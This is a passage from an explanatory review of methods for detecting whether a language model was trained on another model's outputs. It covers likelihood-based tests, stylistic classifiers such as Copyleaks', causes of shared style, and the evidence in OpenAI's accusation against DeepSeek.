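The signal appears after the student has had very little training. The researchers tested a small Qwen model after every 16 training examples, and after 32 the score identified the right teacher in all three cases. Training updated the student's weights once every 16 examples, and the first update was too small to have any effect, so one effective update was enough. The conditions were ideal, though, because the reference model was the student itself one step earlier and nothing else had changed.

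### Choosing the earlier version and the prompts

Outside an experiment, the version of a model from just before distillation may not be available. Rawat and colleagues tried several substitutes with students built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. An older instruct model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, worked perfectly. With a base Llama model as the reference, the method was right about every student of Llama 3.3 and wrong about every student of GPT-OSS.

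A method that answered "Llama" every time would produce this same pattern. The difference between a base model and an instruct model includes all of Meta's post-training, which probably made Llama-like answers easier to predict and hid what GPT-OSS had contributed. A badly chosen reference model can therefore make the method consistently pick the wrong teacher, and collecting more answers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

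A reference model that has learned from the teacher causes a different problem. Jang and colleagues ran the method on their twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1. With the original Qwen models as references, the method traced all twelve to R1 on both sets of mathematics prompts. With the versions that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers as references, it traced only three. R1's influence was present in both the reference and the model being tested, so the subtraction removed most of it.

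The choice of prompts matters less, but only up to a point. Rawat and colleagues could still identify every teacher when they tested student models trained on mathematics with programming tasks. But when Jang and colleagues used two sets of conversation prompts, the method traced none of the twelve R1 descendants with one set and four with the other, even with the correct reference. It also missed most of the students that DeepSeek had trained directly, so later training can't be the main cause of these failures.

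The method can also work with conversation. When Jang and colleagues trained 19 students on conversational answers, it detected the teacher of 13. A more likely explanation is that R1's descendants had learned mainly to work through problems, which ordinary conversation rarely requires. Programming, like mathematics, requires step-by-step work. An investigator should therefore use prompts similar to what the student probably learned from the teacher.

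### Real students and hidden reasoning

The method also worked on models that other people had trained. DeepSeek has released six models, based on Qwen and Llama, that it trained on answers from R1. A separate group trained a seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's answers. Rawat and colleagues identified R1 as the teacher of all seven from ten candidates, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o1 and o3. They didn't know which prompts DeepSeek had used or how it had filtered the answers.

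R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before giving a final answer. On one set of problems it wrote an average of 5,086 words, while its final answers averaged 284. When the researchers removed the working and scored only the final answers, the method didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven student models. The students had learned to begin with working, so they probably gave a low likelihood to answers that began without it, and the answers from several other candidate teachers still included working.

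This matters because closed reasoning models often show only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it. But the problem may be smaller than the total failure in this experiment suggests. A developer who distils a closed model sees the same summaries as an investigator, so the student model never learns from the hidden reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B writes no separate reasoning, yet the method still identified it as the teacher of all seven of its students.

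A developer could also disguise the teacher's style with unusual instructions. The researchers had Llama 3.3 answer in a special format, then trained four students on its answers. The method recognised Llama as the teacher of only two, while guessing would be right for about one. When the researchers first showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's own answers as examples, the method recognised Llama as the teacher of three.

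### Deciding whether distillation happened

Some candidate always has the highest average score, even if none of them taught the student. Rawat and colleagues use the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest average scores, to decide whether the top result is meaningful. If the real teacher is on the list, it should score well above the others.

To choose a threshold for the margin, they tested each of the 19 students on both sets of problems, once with the true teacher on the list and once without it. Answering "distilled" every time would be right in half of the 76 cases. A threshold of 0.067 was right in 85.5% of them, but they had chosen it using these same cases. For the seven real students of R1, it was right only 53.6% of the time.

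A margin can also exceed the threshold by luck, so the researchers added a significance test:

t = (margin − threshold) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of problems and s is the standard deviation, across problems, of the difference between the top two candidates' scores. They compare the margin with the threshold rather than zero because, over 200 problems, even a trivial margin can be significantly greater than zero. If the differences are far from normally distributed, they use a rank-based test.

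Suppose the margin is 0.12, the threshold is 0.067, s is 0.3 and n is 200. Then t is about 2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. Because the investigator picked the best of several candidates, they must multiply the p-value by the number of other candidates. With four candidates in total, the corrected p-value is about 0.02, which is below the usual limit of 0.05, but with ten it rises to about 0.06 and the test fails. The researchers report a detection only if both sets of problems pass this test and point to the same teacher.

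They then checked how well a threshold works on new cases. When they set it without any students built on one of the four smaller models and then tested it on those students, the margin gave the right answer in 82.9% of cases. When they set it without any students of one teacher and tested it on that teacher's students, accuracy fell to 60.5%. The full test, with its significance requirement, gave these results:

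| True teacher | Students detected | False detections with a familiar teacher | False detections with a new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

In the false detections, the researchers had removed the true teacher from the list, and the test named another candidate. "Familiar" means the researchers set the threshold using other students of the same teacher.

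The margin depends far more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-8B write out long reasoning, and learning from them changes a student a great deal. Llama changes its students so little that six of the seven fell short of the threshold. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students would be too low for GPT-OSS's. If GPT-OSS is not among the candidates, its students may still have shifted enough towards Qwen3-8B, the only remaining candidate that reasons at length, to trigger a false detection.

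Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 students of their own and got somewhat worse results. The method detected 11 of the students. It made three false detections when the teacher was familiar and ten, more than half the cases, when the teacher was new. Jang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, SCOUT, which made no false detections in the same test, but the original team had found the same weakness.

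In a commercial dispute, the teacher is usually new in this sense, because nobody has a collection of known students of the latest Claude or GPT model. An investigator could train a few models on that teacher's answers and use them to set the threshold.

The results for R1 suggest that this would help. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold from six of R1's seven students and tested it on the remaining one, the margin gave the correct answer in 92.9% of cases. The full test detected six of the seven students and made no false detections when R1 was off the list. It missed s1.1-32B because, although R1 came first on both sets of problems, the margin on one set was 0.105, below a threshold of 0.176.

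### Several teachers

All these tests assume that a student had one teacher and that learning from it was the last important stage of training. Jang and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails by training each of 18 students on 1,000 answers from a new teacher. The reference-based method identified the new teacher for 11 of the 18 students after only 100 answers, and for 14 by the end. A positive result may therefore identify only the most recent teacher.

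Access to an earlier version of the student is a considerable advantage when many candidates already share the teacher's style. Jang and colleagues retested the seven real students of R1, adding the other six students to each list of candidates. The reference-based method still picked R1 for six of the seven, while SCOUT and the other text-only methods picked it for one.

Nobody has tested this method on rewritten data, which is a harder case. A developer might collect answers from one model and have another paraphrase them before training a student model on them. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would then identify the first model, the paraphraser, both or neither.

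### Unusual characters in o1's and o3's answers

OpenAI's o1 and o3 use special characters unusually often, such as mathematical signs and typographic symbols outside the basic set of 128 that computers have used since the 1960s. Rawat and colleagues made a separate test from this habit. They take an answer from o1 and prepare a second copy in which a code replaces each special character, so that "≥" becomes "\u2265". The two copies have the same content. They then calculate the usual score for each copy and subtract:

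gap = score with the original characters − score with the codes

A positive gap means that the student's preference for o1's answers, compared with the reference model's, depends partly on the characters themselves.

They trained four students on 1,000 answers from o1, including the reasoning summaries OpenAI provides. The students' gaps were between 0.057 and 0.073. For comparison, they tested nine Llama and Gemma models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3. Most had gaps close to zero, but three Gemma 3 models had small, statistically significant gaps of up to 0.037.

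The researchers emphasise that the smallest gap among o1's students is over 50% larger than this. But one of the Gemma 2 models had a gap of −0.073, as far below zero as the largest student's gap was above it. Ordinary changes between two versions of a model can evidently move the measure as much as training on o1 does. The comparison models also differed from their references by a whole generation, whereas each student of o1 differed only by the distillation.

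A more serious gap is that none of the comparison models was a known student of another teacher that uses special characters. Without such a comparison, the test can't show that a model learned the habit from o1 in particular. The researchers treat the signal as a cue and not as sufficient evidence, which seems right.

### QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. The clearest result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its earlier version, QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba released in November 2024, provided a good reference. DeepSeek released R1 between the two, in January 2025. R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers on both sets of problems, well ahead of the next.

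The dates and scores fit the suggestion that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on answers from R1. But the real source may not have been among the nine candidates, and the tests with a missing teacher show how easily a similar reasoning model can be mistaken for it. Alibaba may also have used data from another model that had learned from R1. The result makes some influence from R1 more likely but doesn't show how that influence reached QwQ-32B.

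The evidence is much weaker for GPT-OSS, the reasoning models whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI has published no recent predecessor, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. But GPT-2 XL predates reasoning models, and the difference between it and GPT-OSS reflects almost everything OpenAI has learned about training since 2019. Any modern reasoning model would probably predict R1's long reasoning much better than GPT-2 XL does.

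OpenAI's own o1 ranked low, although it is an obvious candidate for a teacher. The researchers point out that o1 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the method underestimates its influence. R1 may be a proxy for o1 here, since o1 ranked near the top when they tested R1 as a suspected student.

The character test gave GPT-OSS-120B a gap of 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference, more than ten times the largest gap among the known students of o1. GPT-2 XL probably handles special characters badly, which would widen the gap for any modern model, so the larger gap isn't proportionally stronger evidence. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the reference, the gap fell to 0.32. But if both GPT-OSS models learned from the same teacher, comparing them would hide part of the teacher's effect.

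The researchers describe all these results as preliminary. Bob Rotsted, one of the six researchers, works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research along with Apple and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI has a stake in disputes about distillation, so this connection matters most for the findings about o1. However, the paper also raises the possibility that GPT-OSS learned from Chinese models, which doesn't help OpenAI's case. The researchers have published their code, so others can check the method.

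### Testing without an earlier version

Investigators can use the method only if they can get token probabilities from both the student and the earlier version that serves as the reference. A developer could therefore avoid the test by releasing only the final model.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, tried to detect distillation without an earlier version of the student model. Their method needs the student's weights and query access to each candidate teacher. They have tested it only on models that classify or generate images.

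For a classifier, the method uses the student's weights to create artificial images that the student labels confidently and that produce internal activity similar to what was recorded during its training. It then runs these images through the student and each candidate teacher, and picks the candidate whose outputs are closest to the student's. With 100 images, this identified the right teacher 87% to 89% of the time among four candidates on a small set of image categories, and 75% to 79% of the time among three candidates on a larger set.

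For ten public text-to-image models, they gave the student and each candidate an empty prompt and the same random starting point. Comparing 50 pairs of images was enough to identify the right teacher every time, again from three candidates. The empty prompt works well partly because developers often use it when distilling such models.

Deciding whether a particular model was the teacher was also harder here. Each student was paired with its true teacher and two false ones, and a separate statistical test classified 86% of these pairs correctly with 50 images. Answering "no" every time would have been right 67% of the time.

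Shi and colleagues also varied the weight a student's training gave to imitating the teacher versus matching the correct labels. When imitation counted for less than half, the student could be no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model with the same architecture, and the method failed. A language model that learned from a teacher for a small part of its training might also be hard to trace to that teacher.

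They leave language models to future work, and the method may not carry over easily. It compares the current outputs of student and teacher, much like the text-similarity measures that failed for GPT-OSS's students. Two image classifiers can give directly comparable answers to the same picture, but two language models can word the same answer in many ways. Comparing current text can still work for language models, as it does in SCOUT, but the comparison has to use features of style that the content doesn't determine.

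## Why models can sound alike when neither taught the other

A student model usually sounds like its teacher, but two models can also sound alike when neither learned from the other. Their developers may have trained them on the same machine-written text, paid the same people to write and grade answers, or used the same AI judge.

### How similar different models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' answers are when a question has no single right answer. They used GPT-4o to sort questions that people had asked GPT-4 in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept 26,070 open-ended ones, which they named INFINITY-CHAT. Typical questions ask for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. For the main test, they chose 100 questions and had each of 25 models answer every question 50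 times.

The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, then computed the cosine similarity between answers to the same question. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

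Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each question and picked the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model's answers had been distinct from every other model's, all 50 would have come from one model.

Two answers to the same question share its subject and language, and often their length, whatever ideas they contain, so a score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks next to the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the original study were therefore about as close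 as two answers that express different ideas on one subject. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret, because 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models.

Some of the convergence is real. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored that high. They also found that 90% of the original study's metaphors about time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a usable measure of how often people would do so today.

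These scores reflect subject far more than style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to different questions scored 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. Modarres and colleagues took about half their prompts from INFINITY-CHAT, yet their classifier usually identified which of eight models had written a response. Models can evidently reach the same ideas but word them differently, so shared ideas are weaker evidence of lineage than shared wording.

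### Habits from pretraining

Some shared ideas probably come from pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had three small base models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families complete metaphors. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, each model clearly favoured certain comparisons. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

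The researchers then trained the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one odd metaphor for each of five subjects. One example compared time to a sandwich, but the trained model still preferred the river metaphor. It learned an implausible metaphor for time only when the training data contained about five to seven copies of it.

Two models can therefore share a common habit without either having taught the other. A shared odd habit is better evidence of teaching, because a model is unlikely to develop one unaided or pick it up from a single example. However, the experiment covered only metaphors, and habits of wording might spread more easily than ideas. The base models also date from 2024 and 2025, so they may have learned some of their favourite metaphors from chatbot text on the web.

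AI-generated text is now common on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl archive and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, and that this share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

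Visokay and colleagues expect older models to influence the style of newer ones in this way, but they didn't test it. The effect may be smaller than one would expect from the 24% figure, because developers filter web pages before training on them. A developer who favoured well-known sites would also collect less AI text, since the share was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central.

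### Datasets and judges in common

Training on the same dataset can make unrelated models hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues found this with Llama and Gemma models trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A family tree based on the models' answers might place the two close together, although neither had taught the other.

Developers have used this explanation to defend themselves. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that a model from the Chinese company iFlytek appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek blamed a common dataset that included links to OpenAI's developer pages. The explanation is convenient for the company, but the fact that the model named OpenAI isn't enough to refute it, because a model could learn that name from a public dataset as easily as from ChatGPT directly.

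Adhikesaven and colleagues' dependency audit gives an idea of how common shared ancestors are. Their tool, ModSleuth, starts with one model and collects its official papers, documentation and code. An AI agent lists the models and datasets they mention and identifies which version each name refers to. This is often the hard part, because a paper may name only a model family while the code specifies an exact release. The agent records a dependency only if it can attach a passage as evidence, then repeats the search for each ancestor it finds.

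The researchers call a link direct if it affected the model's weights or training data, and indirect if it only influenced decisions, for instance through an evaluation. For Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3, ModSleuth found 1,060 links that a second AI system confirmed. The best general-purpose AI system found 314. With links from separate searches on the same ancestors, ModSleuth's total rises to 1,654, of which 72% are direct. Some chains of links were eight steps long.

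A few model families contributed directly to many later models and datasets: Qwen models to 167, Llama models to 157, DeepSeek models to 81 and GPT-4 to 65. These figures don't measure how much each contribution changed a model's style, but they make shared ancestry a realistic explanation for a resemblance.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super could easily share some of Qwen's habits, even if neither developer used the other's model. The institute used Qwen3-32B to generate answers for Olmo 3's training and to judge Olmo 3's own answers. NVIDIA trained Nemotron on mathematics problems and solutions from Qwen models, and scored Nemotron's answers with a reward model built on another Qwen model. A reward model gives each answer a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

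Reward models and AI judges might also make models more alike by scoring one good answer above another. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. The scores agreed less with the human ratings when people considered the answers about equally good. Developers who used the same reward model might therefore push their models towards the same few answers, even where people would have accepted many, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

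### Contractors and raters in common

Developers also buy training data from the same companies. A writer interviewed for 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI, worked for Mercor, an American data company. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. The managers referred to the customer only as "the client". OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor customers.

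EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes report that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. A Chinese model and an American model could therefore have learned from the same writers, although a supplier may give each customer different data written to different instructions.

The taste of the people who rate answers may also matter. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruct versions of a small Llama model continue the same scientific abstracts. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the instruct model's.

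Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so they recruited people there, mostly in Africa. Participants chose between two abstracts that covered the same research at about the same length, one of which used many more of the words the instruct model overuses. They preferred that one 52.4% of the time. The preference is slight but statistically significant over 4,039 ratings, and Juzek and Ward argue that training on many ratings can amplify it.

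If several developers hire raters with similar tastes, their models could come to overuse the same words. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the Llama model's vocabulary came from raters, because the instruct version also learned from example answers, which may already have contained those words.

### What a match is worth

With so many possible causes, a match means little until an investigator knows how often it would occur without distillation. The likelihood ratio compares the two cases:

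likelihood ratio = probability of a match if the suspect is a student / probability of a match if it is not

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a match. In an invented example, an investigator starts with a 20% probability that a suspect learned from a particular teacher, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The test matches 90% of that teacher's true students. The table shows how much the result depends on unrelated models:

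| Unrelated models that match | Likelihood ratio | Odds after a match | Probability that the suspect is a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 3% | 30 | 7.5 | 88% |

In 1,000 such cases, 200 suspects would be students, and 180 of them would match. If unrelated models match 45% of the time, the other 800 suspects produce 360 matches, twice as many as the students. If the rate is 3%, those 800 produce only 24. The 90% success rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell us whether to believe a match. We also need to know how often unrelated models match before we can interpret the resemblance that Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-text detectors, reported between DeepSeek's writing and OpenAI's.

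Indirect exposure makes a match even harder to interpret. Suppose 200 of the 800 other suspects had trained on a public dataset of the teacher's answers and matched 90% of the time, as true students do. If 3% of the remaining 600 also matched, there would be 198 false matches, and the probability that a matching suspect was a student would fall from 88% to 48%.

A second test may add less evidence than it seems to. An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of two tests only if their errors are independent. If a shared dataset gave two models the same phrases and sentence structures, a test of wording and a test of grammar would probably both wrongly indicate that one model taught the other.

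### The controls a fair test needs

A fair test compares the suspect model with unrelated models released at about the same time. Older models were trained on less AI-written text and different public datasets, so they may produce fewer false matches and make the test look more reliable than it is.

The number of controls matters too. Even if none of ten unrelated models matched, the true match rate among unrelated models could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a match in the invented example would raise the probability from 20% to only about 46%.

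The test also needs models known to have trained on the teacher's text only indirectly, such as through a public dataset. If these match the teacher as often as true students do, the test can detect the teacher's influence but can't show that the suspect's developer collected the teacher's answers itself.

Both kinds of control are hard to find among released models. Rawat and colleagues warn that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. They mostly paired students and teachers from different American companies, reasoning that legal restrictions make distillation between those companies less likely. They acknowledge that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for the Qwen models they also used.

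An investigator can instead make the indirectly exposed controls by training several base models on public datasets that contain the teacher's answers. They could then train several more on answers collected directly from the teacher and check whether the test can distinguish the two groups.

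## Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI soon suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. The dispute, which led to a widely quoted style test, is hard to settle because a developer can use a rival's outputs in the pretraining text, in the example answers that a model learns from later, or in grading the model's own attempts. Evidence about one of these uses is little help in judging the others.

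### OpenAI's accusation

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Tech.co's *Study* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data improperly.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI took the accusation to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. In a memo quoted by a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI also reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. A policy brief from the think tank FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), notes that OpenAI made the memo public and alleged that the copying had continued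 over the past year.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it can't have trained R1 on any OpenAI answers it collected late that year. The memo therefore concerns DeepSeek's later models as well as R1.

News coverage also differs on what DeepSeek is accused of doing. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting on the memo for Reuters, describe distillation as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers. A model that learned only from OpenAI's evaluations might pick up less of OpenAI's wording than one that learned from OpenAI's answers. By April 2026, some people in Washington treated the accusation as settled. In written testimony to the committee, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack.

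### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it pretrained V3-Base, the base model for R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. But the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

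DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. Neither denial covers all of R1's training:

| Stage | What the model learned from | What DeepSeek has said about OpenAI's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of V3-Base | Web pages and e-books | Present on some pages, but not intentionally included in the cooldown |
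| First examples | Thousands of worked solutions in a conversational style | No copied reasoning |
| First round of practice | Rewards for its own attempts at problems | No copied reasoning |
| Further examples | Reasoning examples, plus other answers from V3's post-training | No copied reasoning; the denial doesn't cover the other answers |
| Second round of practice | Rewards from fixed rules and from reward models | No copied reasoning; the denial doesn't cover grading |

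The practice stages use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek first tried this without any example answers. It rewarded V3-Base for correct final answers in the required format, and called the result R1-Zero. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence that V3-Base didn't need worked solutions from OpenAI to become much better at reasoning.

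R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek prepared examples in a more natural style for R1. People rewrote some of the reasoning, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. According to the R1 paper, DeepSeek's own V3 refined the reasoning and summaries. DeepSeek also used V3's judgements to train the reward model for helpfulness.

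These examples changed how the model wrote. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid reasoning style mainly to its own design choices. R1's style therefore comes from the examples as well as reinforcement learning, so the success of R1-Zero doesn't explain why R1 might sound like ChatGPT.

Two outside researchers found DeepSeek's account credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but thought replications by other labs showed that its method probably didn't need them. A developer might still copy answers, even without needing to, to save time or improve a model's writing. DeepSeek has not published the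 training data. Stanford CRFM gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired data, partly because DeepSeek hadn't fully explained what it added between V3 and R1.

### The Copyleaks test

*Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, March 2025) reported that most of R1's writing resembled OpenAI's. All three authors worked for Copyleaks, which sells AI-text detection and advertises the result on its website.

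The researchers trained three classifiers with different designs on English text from four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI. Each classifier had to assign a text to one of the four. The combined system named a family only if all three agreed, and otherwise returned "no agreement". They chose this strict rule because falsely naming a model as the author could have legal and commercial consequences.

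In a test with 50,000 texts from each model family the system was trained to recognize, its classifiers disagreed on only 1.06% of the texts. When they agreed, they were correct about 99.9% of the time.

The researchers then gave 13,000 prompts to four models from outside those families. The table shows how the system labelled their answers (in %):

| Model | OpenAI | Llama | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
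| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2 | – | 25.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26 | 8.8 | 65 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | – | – | 99.3 |
| xAI's Grok-1 | – | – | 100 |

A dash means the researchers give no separate figure, which for R1 and Phi-4 can be at most a fraction of a percent.

The 74.2% figure is the share of R1's texts that all three classifiers assigned to OpenAI. It doesn't measure how similar any one text was to OpenAI's writing, or how much of R1's training data came from OpenAI. Copyleaks' website calls it "stylistic overlap", and Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek's AI a brand-new secondhand ChatGPT?* calls it a 74.2% resemblance, which makes it easy to misread.

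Shai Nisan, Copyleaks' head of data science, was more careful, telling Windows Central that the similarity "doesn't definitively prove" that DeepSeek's model is a derivative and calling for further investigation of its training data.

### What the OpenAI label means

DeepSeek was not one of the four labels, so the system could only choose another family or abstain. A label of "OpenAI" means R1's text looked more like OpenAI's than like Claude's, Gemini's or Llama's. When Sun and colleagues included DeepSeek as an option, their classifier told V3 from GPT-4o 97.2% of the time. DeepSeek's models can therefore have a recognisable style that is still closer to OpenAI's than to those of the other three families.

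The option to abstain makes the test stricter than an ordinary closed-set one, but less so than it seems. The three classifiers were wrong about 1.6%, 0.6% and 2.4% of the texts from known families. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have been wrong about the same text less than once in 200,000 texts. But they agreed on the same wrong family 234 times, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the errors are related. All three classifiers were trained on the same four families, so they would probably all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar model whose style resembled OpenAI's.

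"No agreement" is also a poor measure of originality. If each classifier had picked one of the four labels at random, all three would have agreed on one text in 16, or about 6%. They agreed on none of Grok-1's texts and only 0.7% of Phi-4's, so they must have differed consistently in the labels they assigned to these models. If two classifiers had assigned every Phi-4 text to OpenAI and the third had assigned every one to Llama, the system would have reported 100% "no agreement", even though two classifiers had found a perfect match. The paper gives only the combined result for these models, so readers can't check whether something like this happened.

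The comparison models are also too few and too old. Mixtral came out in December 2023 and Grok-1 in March 2024, when the web contained less chatbot text for a new model to learn from. Phi-4 is closer in age to R1 but is unsuitable as an unrelated control. With only two controls left, the true match rate among unrelated models could be as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level, even if neither control counts as a match.

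Other detection companies had noticed something similar. Originality AI's detectors usually lose some accuracy on a new model until the company retrains them, but they recognised DeepSeek's text as machine-written more than 99% of the time before any retraining. According to BGR, the company suggested that DeepSeek's model might be a distilled version of ChatGPT. AI Aware got similar results for DeepSeek-V3, but also for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and for WizardLM-2. It suggested that repeated distillation across the industry might be making good models write alike. If so, DeepSeek isn't the only model whose writing resembles OpenAI's.

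### Phi-4 as a missed case

The publicity around the Copyleaks study presented Phi-4 as a contrast to R1. Aimuengheuwa (2025), in *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?*, credited Phi-4 with "99.3% Independence", and Fudzilla took the result as confirmation that Microsoft had developed the model independently. Bitton and colleagues concluded only that Phi-4's style was very distinct from that of the four families.

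Microsoft's own documentation contradicts the claim of independence. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) calls GPT-4o Phi-4's teacher and says that earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4. It also emphasises that Phi-4 beats GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests.

Most of Phi-4's training data was synthetic. In pretraining, 40% of the tokens came from synthetic datasets and another 15% from web pages that a model had rewritten. The clearest use of OpenAI's outputs came later, in preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to produce the better one. For one round, Microsoft made about 850,000 pairs from answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself. GPT-4o judged the answers on accuracy, style and detail.

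Phi-4 therefore learned from OpenAI's answers and from GPT-4o's judgments of style, yet the Copyleaks system assigned at most 0.7% of Phi-4's texts to OpenAI. Used as a test for training on OpenAI's outputs, the system missed the only clear case in the sample.

The way Microsoft made Phi-4's synthetic data may explain the miss. Many of the 50 broad types involved rewriting passages into exercises or having a model criticise and revise its own work, which could have diluted GPT-4o's usual chat style. But some resemblance probably survived, since Sun and colleagues' classifier assigned more than half of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4 when ChatGPT wasn't an option.

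R1's resemblance to OpenAI's models is still real, but the miss shows that a developer can train a model on OpenAI's outputs without the Copyleaks system detecting it. A "no agreement" result therefore doesn't rule out such training. The system also didn't recognise any known student in the study, so the study doesn't provide the match rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### The likelihood test of R1

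Rawat and colleagues tested which candidate models' answers R1 predicts better than an earlier model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Base, does. The earlier model is much smaller than R1 and was not trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, which the researchers take as a sign that R1 might have learned from one of them or been influenced by it.

The list of candidates makes the ranking less informative. Five of the nine, including o3 and two versions of Claude Opus, came out after R1, so R1 can't have been trained on their outputs. Of the other four, only o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview are reasoning models. Any reasoning model would probably predict their written reasoning better than an old base model does, so those two might have ranked highest among the four even without any distillation.

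One comparison favours OpenAI's suspicion. When Rawat and colleagues tested GPT-OSS with an even older reference model, o1 ranked low, so a distant reference doesn't automatically put o1 near the top. But the two tests used different references and suspects, so this is only weak evidence.

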